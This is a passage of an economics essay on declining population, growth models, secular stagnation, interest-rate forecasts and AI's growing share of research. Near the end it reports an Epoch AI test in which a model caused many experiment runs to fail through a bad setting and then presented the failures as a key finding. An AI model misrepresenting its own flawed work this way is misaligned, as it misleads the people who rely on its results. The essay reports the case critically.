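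These limits weaken forecasts of explosive growth more than they weaken the idea that AI can make up for a shrinking population. With a λ of 1 and a β of 3, keeping growth at 1% while the population shrinks by 1% a year would require AI to raise the effort of each remaining researcher by about 4% a year. That rate would be hard to sustain for a century, but explosive growth would require a much faster one.

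### How more automation could slow discovery

In a few models, automating more of research eventually slows discovery, because firms pay for research in the hope of profits and AI can shorten the time they have to earn them.

Aghion and colleagues describe innovation as a two-step process. Machines first discover a new general technology, and people then invent a product that uses it. The inventor profits until the next product replaces it. If AI makes the first step faster, each product becomes obsolete sooner, so firms spend less on the second step. When the first step becomes instantaneous, nobody pays for the second and growth stops.

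This extreme result is fragile. If AI can also do the second step, growth can explode again. And if speeding up the first step costs money, firms will stop paying for it once little human research is left to use it.

Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, study which ideas firms choose to combine. Combining ideas from similar fields is fairly easy but brings small improvements. Ideas from distant fields are harder to combine, but a success is worth more and gives other researchers more to build on. AI makes distant combinations easier, but this also helps rivals, who can replace a firm's product sooner. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms may therefore turn to safer and smaller improvements.

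In the main simulation by Bazzichi and colleagues, firms become more ambitious until AI does about 80% of research tasks, and less ambitious after that. Knowledge still grows faster throughout, because small discoveries become more frequent. With other parameter values, ambition peaks when AI does about 25% of the tasks, and knowledge growth peaks at about 70%. The reversal disappears if distant discoveries create no more opportunities for rivals than nearby ones.

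Bazzichi and colleagues chose these values for illustration, so the simulations show that a slowdown is possible, not that it is likely. Their main model also assumes that the price of AI stays constant relative to wages, which leaves out the fall in computing costs that could offset a shrinking population.

Bazzichi and colleagues also describe work by Gans, who finds an opposite danger, from highly capable AI. In Gans's models, AI fills in the gaps between things researchers already know. Moderately capable AI raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find. Highly capable AI encourages researchers to explore further from existing knowledge, which spreads their knowledge more thinly and can slow growth even though each researcher is more productive.

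Governments could respond to the loss of profits with longer or stronger patent protection, which Bazzichi and colleagues suggest might encourage more ambitious research. Governments could also fund such research directly, since a university laboratory with a grant does not need to recover its costs before a rival makes its discovery obsolete.

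## The case that fewer people means too little investment

In Solow's model, people invest whatever they save, so a country with a shrinking workforce ends up with more capital per worker. John Maynard Keynes in Britain and Alvin Hansen in the United States had already doubted that all savings get invested in the 1930s, when birth rates had fallen and millions of people were out of work. They argued that firms with few new customers may not want to invest as much as households want to save. If so, the economy produces less than it could.

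### Houses, roads and machines for newcomers

Keynes and Hansen saw the houses, roads and machines that newcomers need as a support for spending. If a country's capital is worth three years' output, population growth of 1% takes investment worth 3% of a year's output. Rising living standards need more capital in the same way. If capital is worth v years of output, the population grows at n and output per person at g, the investment needed each year, as a share of output, is

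v × (n + g)

If a country needs capital worth three times its annual output, and its output per person grows by 1.5% a year, then besides replacing worn-out capital it needs to invest 7.5% of its output when its population grows by 1% a year, 4.5% when its population is constant, and 1.5% when its population shrinks by 1% a year. If people go on saving 7.5% of output, savings exceed the investment needed by 3% of output with a constant population and by 6% with a shrinking one.

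Keynes (1937) made a similar calculation for Britain in the lecture *Some Economic Consequences of a Declining Population*. He put the country's capital at about four years' income and thought people would save 8% to 15% of their income if everyone had work. That was enough to increase the capital stock by 2% to 4% a year. But living standards had seldom risen by more than 1% a year, so such improvements would use only half of the savings even at the lower figure. Population growth had used much of the rest. Between 1860 and 1913, Britain's population had risen by about 50% and its standard of living by about 60%, and Keynes attributed roughly half of the increase in capital to the larger population.

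Population growth also protects firms that build too much. If a town has 2% too many shops and grows by 1% a year, it needs them all after two years. In a shrinking town, the surplus gets worse. Keynes therefore expected firms to become more pessimistic once the population started to fall, and warned that the first effects could be disastrous.

In *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth*, Hansen (1939) named three reasons people had to invest: inventions, new territory and population growth. Before the First World War, output per person grew by about 1.5% a year in both western Europe and the United States, while total output grew by 3% and nearly 4% respectively. Capital grew about as fast as total output. Hansen inferred that population growth accounted for about 40% of new capital in western Europe and 60% in the United States. With the frontier settled and population growth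 slowing, inventions were the only one of the three reasons left.

Firms could instead use more capital for each unit of output, as they do in Solow's model, where they invest even when returns are low. Hansen found little evidence of this in the statistics and doubted that cheap loans alone would persuade firms to build. Keynes was more hopeful. He agreed that a constant population makes it easier to raise living standards, provided that people use the resources it frees. He therefore wanted lower interest rates and a more equal distribution of income, since people with less money spend a larger share of it.

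The baby boom brought back population growth, so the prediction was never properly tested. In *The costs of a declining population*, the Financial Times (2020) writes that Keynes was worrying "a couple of generations too soon".

### How saving can cause unemployment

Hansen called the danger secular stagnation, where "secular" means long-lasting. He described "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and leave many people without work. The modern version of the theory depends on interest rates.

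When the population stops growing, firms and home buyers borrow less. People may also save more, because they expect a long retirement. The interest rate then falls, which makes more projects worth building and gives people less reason to save. The natural rate of interest is the rate at which saving equals investment and everyone who wants a job has one.

A central bank can cut its interest rate to follow the natural rate down, but not much below zero, because people can hold cash instead. Borrowers care about the real rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. With inflation at 2%, the lowest real rate is about −2%, so the central bank cannot match a natural rate of −3%.

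Saving then exceeds investment, and firms cannot sell everything they produce. They lay off workers, whose incomes fall until they can no longer save as much. Suppose the gap is 3% of output and people save 30 cents less for each dollar of income they lose. Income must then fall by 10% to close the gap, even if firms do not cut investment further. If inflation also falls, the real interest rate rises and the slump deepens.

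Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the idea in 2013, when interest rates had been near zero for almost five years and the American recovery was still weak. Gauti Eggertsson and Neil Mehrotra then built a model in which such a slump can last indefinitely. In it, young people borrow, middle-aged people save and old people spend their savings. Having fewer young people therefore means fewer borrowers for the same number of savers.

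Economists disagree about how much of the fall in interest rates since 1970 came from population change. Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2025) compare several estimates in *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*. Eggertsson, Mehrotra and Robbins put the effect at 3.7 percentage points between 1970 and 2015, Rachel and Summers at 1.9 points over almost the same period, and Peruffo and Platzer at 0.7 points. Auclert and colleagues' own estimate is about 1.6 points since 1950. They think the Eggertsson estimate is too high, partly because ageing increases the wealth people want to hold by much more in that model than in the data.

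Recent history counts against a permanent slump. In 2023 the US central bank raised its interest rate above 5%, and unemployment stayed below 4% for most of the year. But the government was also borrowing heavily, which puts savings to use and is one of the remedies Hansen discussed. The episode shows that an ageing country can avoid secular stagnation, but not that it would do so without large public deficits.

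### The argument that ageing raises interest rates

Charles Goodhart and Manoj Pradhan predict the opposite in *The Great Demographic Reversal* (2020). Workers produce more than they consume, while pensioners consume without producing, so goods are plentiful and inflation is low when there are many workers for each pensioner. When the ratio falls, spending grows faster than output and workers can demand higher pay, so inflation rises. Retired people also spend their savings, which raises interest rates. Goodhart and Pradhan expect investment to hold up better than saving, since firms will buy machines to replace scarce workers and old people tend to stay in their homes.

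Japan seems to contradict this, because it aged early and had very low inflation and interest rates for decades. Goodhart and Pradhan reply that Japan aged while China and eastern Europe were adding hundreds of millions of workers to the world economy. Japanese firms could build factories abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do. Inflation rose sharply in 2021 and 2022, soon after their book appeared, but the pandemic and the war in Ukraine are simpler explanations than ageing, which is gradual.

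Their argument about saving is weaker. Auclert and colleagues point out that the wealth people want to hold is a better guide to long-run interest rates than the amount they save each year, which can be misleading. A retired couple may spend some of their savings every year and still own far more than a couple in their twenties. A slowly growing economy also needs less saving to keep its wealth constant relative to output. If households want wealth worth six years of output, they must save 12% of output when the economy grows by 2% a year, but only 6% when it grows by 1%. So the saving rate can halve without making capital scarcer.

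### What capital will earn by 2100

The simulation by Benzell and colleagues extends this reasoning to the whole world. It divides more than 150 countries into 17 regions. People in each region work, save and retire, and capital moves to wherever it earns the most. As the world ages, there are more retired people with savings for each worker. The return on capital falls from 5.9% in 2017 to 2.8% in 2050 and 1.6% in 2100.

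Much of the saving comes from China. By 2100, Chinese residents have about a third of their wealth invested abroad, and foreigners own more than half of the capital in the United States. Capital in the United States rises from 3.0 to 5.8 times annual output. The return on capital before tax and depreciation is capital's share of output divided by that ratio, so the US return falls from about 11% to 6%.

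Benzell and colleagues also tried a lower birth rate and a version with what they call transformative AI, in which capital's share of American output rises from 34% in 2017 to 60% in 2050. With a 60% share, capital worth 5.8 years of output would earn about 10% a year before tax and depreciation instead of 6%.

| Simulation | World population in 2100 | World output in 2100, as a multiple of 2017 | Output per person in 2100, as a multiple of 2017 | Return on capital in 2050 | Return on capital in 2100 |
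|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 9.7 billion | 6.5 | 4.9 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Half a child fewer per woman | 6.7 billion | 4.4 | 4.9 | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Transformative AI | 9.7 billion | 7.9 | 6.0 | 7.4% | 6.1% |

In the main simulation, world output per worker grows by 2.1% a year. If women have half a child fewer on average, output per person is 9.5% higher in 2050 than in the main simulation, because there are fewer children to support. By 2100, output per person is about the same as in the main simulation, but total output is almost a third lower. Similarly, ending immigration to the United States in 2025 makes American output 39% lower by 2100, but output per person only about 5% lower, because the population is also much smaller.

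These figures do not disprove secular stagnation, because in the simulation firms always find a use for savings and everyone who wants work finds it. Excess saving therefore lowers the return on capital instead of causing unemployment. But a return of 1.6% would leave central banks little room to cut interest rates in a recession. Auclert and colleagues put the average real return on American assets in 2024 at 4.2%, and the safe rate that the government pays about three points lower. If that gap persisted, a 1.6% return on capital would imply a safe real rate of about −1.4%. With 2% inflation, a central bank would have to keep its rate near 0.6% even in good times.

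### Why the forecasts differ

Benzell and colleagues write that Auclert and colleagues expect the return on capital to rise by 2100. That is true only if the US government lets its debt keep growing.

Auclert and colleagues compare the wealth people want to hold with the assets available, which are capital, government bonds and claims on firms' profits. Between 1950 and 2024, the demand for American assets rose by 390% of GDP at unchanged interest rates, while the supply rose by only 30%, so returns fell. They expect ageing to add another 220% of GDP to demand by 2100. But ageing also raises spending on pensions and health care. If the government keeps taxes and benefits as they are and borrows to cover the shortfall, its debt rises by more than 500% of GDP, and interest rates must eventually rise to persuade people to hold it.

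If the government instead kept its debt at about 100% of GDP, as in 2024, the safe rate would be nearly a percentage point lower in 2100 than today. It could let the debt reach 250% of GDP without paying a higher rate. Benzell and colleagues assume that every government keeps its debt constant relative to GDP by raising taxes, including payroll taxes. So the two teams agree that ageing by itself lowers returns, and disagree mainly about what governments will do. Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues also predicted lower returns in an earlier study of many countries, *Demographics, Wealth, and Global Imbalances in the Twenty-First Century*.

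Even with constant debt, the fall is much larger in Benzell and colleagues' simulation, partly because they include the growth of Chinese savings. Auclert and colleagues assume that foreign demand for American assets stays at its present level. Their model also includes profitable firms, whose shares become more valuable when interest rates fall and so absorb some of the extra savings. In Benzell and colleagues' simulation, competition removes such profits.

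Benzell and colleagues criticise Auclert and colleagues for comparing long-run outcomes without calculating the path between them. This matters less because Rachel (2025) did calculate the path, using a simpler model, and Auclert and colleagues report that the results are broadly consistent with theirs. Benzell and colleagues also object that returns depend on the world market, not on American fiscal policy alone. That is reasonable, but it does not support their forecast of very low returns if most ageing countries borrow. The world supply of government bonds would then rise, and American savers would not be the only ones buying them. A return as low as 1.6% therefore requires governments everywhere to raise taxes or cut benefits enough to stop their debts from growing faster than output.

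### Fewer new firms

A slowly growing workforce also needs fewer new firms. Suppose existing firms lose a net 3% of their workers each year, as some close and others expand. If the workforce grows by 2% a year, new firms must hire about 5% of it to keep everyone employed. That share falls to 3% if the workforce is constant, and to 2% if it shrinks by 1% a year.

The American record fits this account. Labour force growth slowed from over 2% a year in the 1970s to under 1% in the 2010s, and new firms fell from about 13% of all firms around 1980 to about 8%. In a 2019 paper, Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin attributed roughly two-thirds of this fall to slower growth in the supply of workers. They found the same relationship across American states. Firms of a given age also survived and grew about as well as before, which would be surprising if regulation or something else had made business harder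 for everyone.

With fewer new firms, the average firm gets older. Old firms tend to be larger, so more people work for large firms even if no firm behaves differently. Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania (2022) found that this ageing fully explained the growing concentration of American employment in large firms and helped explain why workers receive a smaller share of output.

A fall in the number of new firms might hold back living standards, because new firms bring new products to market and force old firms to improve or close. Peters and Walsh (2021) built a semi-endogenous growth model to estimate the effect. In their model, when population growth slows, living standards rise faster for about two decades and more slowly after that. The long-run loss comes partly from the assumption that ideas depend on people, which Jones's models also make. Their result is a reason not to judge the effects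 of slow population growth too early, but it is not independent evidence for the Empty Planet result.

### AI as a new use for savings

Hansen hoped for new industries that would need as much capital as railways or cars once did. Artificial intelligence now looks like one. The largest American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and their chips. By the earlier arithmetic, a fall of one percentage point in population growth frees savings worth 3% of output, or about 900 billion dollars a year in an economy of 30 trillion. AI investment is therefore large enough to replace much of the demand for capital that slower population growth removes.

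It may not do so for long. Suppose that companies spend 500 billion dollars a year on chips that last five years. After five years, every purchase replaces an old chip and the stock stops growing. If they spent the same amount on buildings that last fifty years, the stock would grow for fifty years. Data centres also need buildings and power stations, but much of their cost is equipment that quickly becomes obsolete. Hansen noted that American companies kept laying new railway track at a steady rate in the late nineteenth century, but that this was not enough to support the economy. In his view, when a great industry stops growing, the economy stagnates unless another industry takes its place.

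AI could also increase saving by shifting income from workers to the owners of machines, who save more of it. Auclert and colleagues find that Americans with 10% more lifetime income own about 16% more wealth, so greater inequality raises the demand for assets and lowers interest rates. But they calculate that interest rates would rise if AI raised productivity growth to 3% a year.

In the simulation with transformative AI, demand for capital exceeds the extra saving, and returns rise. They rise partly because households expect to be richer and so save less at first. Capital also moves to the regions that adopt the technology early, especially the United States. China does not adopt it until 2042, because its labour is still cheap, and India and most of Africa do not adopt it this century. World output is therefore only 2% higher in 2050 than without transformative AI, though it is 23% higher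 by 2100.

The simulation assumes this technology rather than predicting it. Benzell and colleagues cite an argument by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish that if investors expected such rapid growth, people would already be borrowing against their future incomes and long-term real interest rates would be rising. If the technology arrives, countries that are slow to use it may face the opposite of secular stagnation. According to Silicon Continent's *r without g*, Europe could have to pay higher interest rates because of AI growth elsewhere, without the faster growth that would help it afford them.

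## Whether research can keep growing when the population does not

In Jones's second model, ideas get harder to find, so growth lasts only if research effort keeps rising. How fast it must rise depends on β, and Jones's values for β come from a set of case studies, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

### How Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity

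They define research productivity as

growth rate of a technology ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is spending on research and development divided by the wage of skilled workers. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. The industry has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half of the money pays for equipment, the industry employs only 500 scientists, but the measure is still 1,000 because it includes spending on equipment.

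If ideas did not get harder to find, a constant number of effective researchers would produce a constant growth rate. Computer chips are the best-known test. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a growth rate of 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each doubling needed about 14% more research than the one before.

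Research productivity fell more steeply for crops. American corn yields kept rising, but the growth in yields per effective researcher fell by about 10% a year between 1969 and 2009 if only research on better seeds counts, and by about 6% if research on crop protection counts too. The study also found that each additional year of life saved by new treatments for cancer or heart disease took more and more clinical trials and scientific articles.

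Effective research effort in the American economy as a whole has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has fallen by almost half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, or 5.1% a year. If λ is 1, research productivity falls by β% each time technology improves by 1%. TFP grew by about 1.6% a year, so β is 5.1 ÷ 1.6, or about 3.

| Technology | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Research needed after technology doubles, to keep the same growth rate |
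|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| US agriculture, 1970–2007 | 3.7% | 2.2 | 4.6 times |
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 3.1 | 8.6 times |
| Corn, seeds and crop protection, 1969–2009 | 6.2% | 4.5 | 23 times |

### What critics dispute

Clancy finds broad agreement about the data but not about how to interpret them. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant while corn yields rose steadily by 1.5 bushels per acre a year, from about 100 to about 150. The growth rate of yields therefore fell from 1.5% to 1.0% a year. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, ideas got harder to find, but critics reply that the same research effort still added 1.5 bushels per acre each year.

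This dispute matters less than it seems to when the population is shrinking. If constant research effort adds a constant amount, β is 1 in Jones's formula, and growth of 1% a year still requires research effort to rise by 1% a year. If β is 1 and the population shrinks by 1% a year, living standards still approach a ceiling, but it is 100% above today's level rather than 59%.

Guzey and Rischel, whom Clancy cites, argue that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology. People replaced horses with cars instead of breeding faster horses. Improving any one technology may get harder, but people can keep starting new ones. Medicine moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy to gene therapy, yet saving a year of life still took more research than before. Although firms can switch to whatever pays best, American firms needed more and more research to raise their sales, employment or market value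 by a given percentage. A study by Boeing and Hünermund found the same for firms in China and Germany.

The figures for the whole economy are less reliable. TFP growth can slow for reasons unrelated to research, and Vollrath attributes part of the American slowdown since 2000 to higher spending on services and to workers moving less often. Recorded research may also have grown faster than actual research, because many inventors in the 1930s worked in places that kept no research accounts. If actual research grew only half as fast as recorded research, β would be about 1.8.

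Growth per researcher can also fall when researchers find as many ideas as ever but firms get less growth out of them. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the inference that slow growth means ideas are scarce. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tested that inference with four decades of data on firms. Patents per unit of research rose. An increase in a firm's patents was associated with about as much productivity growth as before, but the average firm grew more slowly after accounting for patents. Patents are a rough count of ideas, since a firm can split one invention into several patents. If Fort and colleagues are right, a shrinking population would find it easier to keep producing ideas than a β of 3 suggests, but it would still have to replace whatever else used to make firms grow.

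*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, finds that research raised firms' output by more than it used to, and that innovations made rivals' technology obsolete sooner. If a firm's research earns it ten dollars, but six of them come from rivals whose products are now out of date, the economy gains only four. Research can therefore become more rewarding for firms while the economy gets less growth from each researcher.

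Science shows signs of slowing. Clancy reports that before the 1970s, nearly 90% of the Nobel Prizes in science went to work published in the previous 20 years, compared with about half today. Papers and patents also cite older work than they used to. The cause could be the way countries organise research or the age of the researchers. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) reports that older scientists are better at linking previously unconnected work, but younger ones are more likely to replace established ideas. Low birth rates make the research workforce older, so they could slow discovery even before they reduce the number of researchers.

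The evidence is strong that steady growth has needed more and more research, but much weaker that β is 3. Le Van and colleagues study what would happen if discovery became much harder still. In their model, knowledge can pile up until new discoveries no longer replace what goes out of date. The stock of knowledge then shrinks, discoveries become easier, and the cycle starts again. They chose the values as a stress test, not as an estimate of the real economy.

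### Where past growth came from

American output per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s, even though ideas have become harder to find. Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* divides this growth by source.

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
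| Population growth | 0.3 |

The last two rows show growth from new ideas. Research effort rose by about 3% a year. One percentage point came from population growth and two came from a rising share of people doing research, including in countries that once did little. With γ at one-third, this adds 1% a year to output per person.

One way to use talent better is to let more people enter professions that once excluded them. White men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62% in 2010 (Hsieh, Hurst, Jones and Klenow, 2019).

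Population growth therefore accounts for less than a sixth of the total. If it changed from +1% to −1% a year and nothing else changed, growth would eventually be about 0.7 percentage points lower. But population growth is the only source in the table that could have continued forever. People cannot spend their whole lives in school, and the shares who work or do research cannot exceed 100%.

### How long the research share can rise

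With a β of 3, research effort must rise by 3% a year to sustain growth of 1% a year. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, the share of people doing research must rise by 4% a year. Starting from 1%, the share would reach 100% after about 115 years, leaving nobody to do other work.

| Population | Required rise in the research share | Years for the share to go from 1% to 10% | Years to go from 1% to 100% |
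|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1% a year | 2% a year | 115 | 230 |
| Constant | 3% a year | 77 | 154 |
| Shrinks by 1% a year | 4% a year | 58 | 115 |
| Shrinks by 3.4% a year | 6.4% a year | 36 | 72 |

With Jones's other pair of values, a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2, the result is 126 years instead of 115. The limit also applies when research is measured by spending, because a country cannot spend more than its whole income on research. Machines that can do researchers' work would relax the limit only if they kept getting cheaper or better.

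If the share stops at 10% and the population shrinks by 1% a year, output per person would grow by 1% a year for 58 years and then slow down. By Jones's formulas, it would approach 2.8 times today's level, compared with 1.6 times if the share had stayed at 1%. These figures leave out the goods the extra researchers would otherwise have made.

Firms have little reason to raise the share this much. *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* (Kuruc 2024) models workers who choose between an ordinary job and looking for an idea to sell. A larger population makes a patent more valuable, but it raises wages by just as much, so the share of people who look for ideas does not depend on population size.

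The value of a patent can depend on population growth, because a patent earns its profits over many years. At an interest rate of 5%, a 20-year patent whose profits rise in line with total output is worth about 16% less if output grows by 0.5% a year than if it grows by 2.5%. Lower interest rates could offset this loss, but they would not raise the research share by 4% every year. Governments would probably have to pay for much of that increase.

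### Unused talent

Some of the extra researchers could come from countries and groups that have so far supplied few. China and India together have about twice as many people as all the high-income countries. If they did as much research per person as rich countries do, the population supporting research would triple. That would be enough for research effort to grow by the required 4% a year for 27 years. China has already made part of this gain by greatly expanding its research, and its population is shrinking.

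Women are another large source of potential inventors. Brouillette found that women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016. If they invented as often as men, there would be about 76% more inventors, which would cover the required increase for 14 years. In 2019, Bell, Chetty and co-authors reported that American children of the richest 1% of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. They estimated that the country would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented as often as white men from rich families. Four times as many inventors would cover the required increase for 35 years.

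Adding these periods together would count some of the same growth twice, because the fourfold figure already includes women, and a woman who leaves accounting for a laboratory also raises the research share. But removing barriers lets a country recruit researchers who are as able as those it already has. If it instead recruited more and more people with little aptitude for research, ten times as many researchers would produce less than ten times the research effort.

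Even if the research population tripled and the share of it doing research rose tenfold, research effort would rise only 30-fold, enough for 85 years of growth. That is a long time for economic policy, but the Empty Planet result concerns a population that shrinks forever.

### Fewer children with more education

In 2013, Strulik, Prettner and Prskawetz published a model in which research depends on the total skill of the population, the number of people times their average skill. As parents get richer, they have fewer children and spend more on educating each one. Average skill can then rise faster than the number of people falls, so productivity can grow faster while population growth slows. This fits the experience of many countries better than a model that includes only the number of people. Strulik and colleagues apply this result to the medium run, when fertility is below replacement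 in nearly all rich countries.

If another year of schooling makes people 10% more skilled, one extra year per decade offsets a population decline of 1% a year. Goldin and Katz found that Americans born between 1876 and 1951 gained schooling almost this fast, at about 0.8 years a decade. At South Korea's birth rate, offsetting the decline would take an extra year of schooling every three years. These gains would only keep total skill constant, but with a β of 3, growth of 1% a year requires total skill to rise by 3% a year. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, each person's skill would then have to rise by 4% a year, which takes an extra year of schooling every two or three years.

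Education could plausibly make up for a slow population decline for a few decades, especially in countries where many people still leave school early. For growth to continue forever, Boikos and colleagues needed skills to grow without limit, and longer schooling cannot provide that. People who study longer also start research later.

### When researchers spread across products

At the end of the 1990s, Young, Peretto and Howitt published models in which steady growth does not require a growing population. Economists call these second-generation models because they followed Romer's. In them, a larger population makes more kinds of products, and researchers spread across those products.

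Suppose that 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten on each. If the population doubles, 2,000 researchers work on 200 products, and each product still has ten. Products therefore improve no faster than before. Growth depends on

research effort ÷ number of products

If the number of products rises and falls with the population, a constant research share gives constant growth, even in a population that shrinks.

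But the number of products may not fall with the population. If the population halves and people still want all 100 products, only five researchers work on each, and growth halves. If the number of products stays constant, growth fades as quickly as the population does, and the ceiling is the same as in the fully endogenous model.

If products do disappear, people lose variety. When the elasticity of substitution between products is 4, losing 1% of them lowers output per person by about 0.33%. If that happened every year while better products added 1%, output per person would still grow by about 0.67% a year. This is the most hopeful case for a shrinking population, because growth continues without a rising research share. It requires the number of products to fall in step with the population and, at least in the model with an elasticity of 4, the gain from better products to exceed the loss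 of variety. Kuruc also cites Jones's finding that in second-generation models a larger population is richer per person, even where its income per person does not grow faster.

In second-generation models, constant research on a single product improves it at a constant rate, whereas in semi-endogenous models the improvement slows. Chips are a useful test of the two. Chip research increased 18-fold, but chips did not improve any faster. Researchers moving to other industries cannot explain this, because the figures count only chip research. A defender of the second-generation models could reply that firms now make many kinds of chip, so research on each kind rose by less, but that reply is harder to make for corn.

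Ha and Howitt reached the opposite conclusion in 2007 from figures for the whole American economy. Growth in the number of researchers had slowed since the 1950s, but TFP growth had not slowed as much, and research spending had stayed a fairly steady share of output. Their evidence covers every industry, whereas the case studies of single products cover only industries with good data. But semi-endogenous models predict that TFP growth responds slowly, often over several decades, so a few decades of steady growth are only weak evidence against them. The case studies are more direct evidence, and they favour the semi-endogenous models.

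### Does population only change the speed of history?

Kuruc accepts that more people find ideas sooner, but denies that this makes the average life better. If halving the population delays the birth of someone as talented as Mozart, it also halves the number of people alive in each year before then, so the same number of people live without the music either way.

Kuruc compares two histories in which 20 billion people each live for 100 years. A life-improving invention takes a trillion person-years of effort (a person-year is one year of one person's life). In the first history, 10 billion people live in the first century and another 10 billion in the second. The invention arrives after 100 years, so half of the people never have it and the other half have it all their lives. In the second history, all 20 billion live at once. The invention arrives after 50 years, and everyone has it for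 half of their life. In both histories, people live a trillion person-years without the invention and a trillion with it.

If λ is 1, technology depends only on the total number of person-years lived so far. In Jones's figures, with a β of 3 and growth of 1% today, the ceiling for a population that shrinks by 1% a year is the level that a constant population reaches after 100 years. By then the constant population has lived as many person-years as the shrinking one ever will. Averaged over those person-years, output per person is 34% above today's level in both cases. After that, the constant population goes on to have more people, who are richer still.

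The exact balance depends on λ, because spreading lives out over time helps if researchers who live at the same time duplicate one another's work. With a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2, the shrinking population approaches a level 91% above today's, while the constant one reaches a level 73% above today's after the same number of person-years.

Lost knowledge, by contrast, favors a larger population, because people benefit from living soon after a discovery. In Kuruc's simulations with a λ of 0.75, a larger population makes each life slightly worse if 0.1% of knowledge disappears each year and slightly better if 0.3% does. Nobody has measured the rate of loss well enough to know which result applies.

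The risk of human extinction can also change the result. If an asteroid will strike on a fixed date, a larger population means more people live before then, and the additional lives are the richest ones. If a dangerous invention will end humanity, a larger population reaches it sooner, and the total number of lives is the same. Kuruc cites a forecasting exercise in which specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, with 0.004% from natural causes. The invention case is therefore more relevant for this century, though new technology can also reduce the danger.

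Kuruc's argument concerns everyone who will ever live, but people alive today have different interests. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, output per person after 50 years is 4.5% lower than it would be with a constant population, assuming a β of 3. A 20-year-old today would bear that loss. The matching gain goes to people who would otherwise have been born earlier, when there was less knowledge.

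Kuruc's argument greatly weakens the claim that fewer ideas make lives worse when a population settles at a smaller size, provided that humanity lasts long enough for the same total number of people to live. A population that shrinks forever does not meet this condition. Its main loss is the later, richer lives that nobody gets to live, though economists who use the same growth model can disagree about whether that counts as a loss.

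## How much of the work AI does now

To make up for a population that isn't growing, AI has to do an increasing share of both research and ordinary production. By December 2026, it was producing most of the new solutions to famous open problems in mathematics. It was doing much less of the research that needs judgement or experiments, and its effect on production was still too small to identify in national statistics.

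### Mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. In six months, AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100, more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025. In November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, working with the company's Claude models. The formal proof is 17 million lines long, as Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, and is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

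Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) reports that 95 of the top 300 mathematical problems were resolved in 2026, only seven of them by people working without AI. It estimates that six months of progress equaled about 25 years at the old pace, which makes progress about 50 times as fast as before.

The results are also cheap. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe an October release in which OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them. Of these results, 63% were full solutions. The authors estimate the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. Even if every failed attempt cost as much as a success, each result would cost $1,100 to $11,000, less than a month's pay for a mathematician earning $150,000 a year. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements.

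But mathematics is a small part of research. American universities spend about 1% of their research money on it, and companies spend far more on research than universities do, mostly to develop products. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expected some of the ideas in them to have practical value eventually.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5 and AI makes some of them 50 times as fast. The weak-links formula then implies that total research output rises by only 1% if those tasks account for 1% of the cost of research, but nearly doubles if they account for half. So the effect on growth depends on how far AI's success in mathematics spreads to other research.

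### Research without an answer key

We would expect AI to spread first in AI research, since the companies that build the models know best how to use them. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. But if writing code took 40% of a researcher's time and AI made it ten times as fast, the researcher would get only 56% more done.

The rest of the job is harder to automate. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes InnovationEval, a test of whether AI can automate AI research, and says the short answer is "not yet". *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that leading AI agents wrote on their own. It describes a "growing chasm" between tasks whose success is easy to check, such as proofs and programs, and open-ended tasks, where someone has to decide what is worth doing.

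Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found a similar gap when it tested AI on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to its employees. In one task, a model had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the other models' word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues write that every task at the 65% level would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it. However, Epoch had to drop basic chart-making from the test because AI now does it well enough for everyday use.

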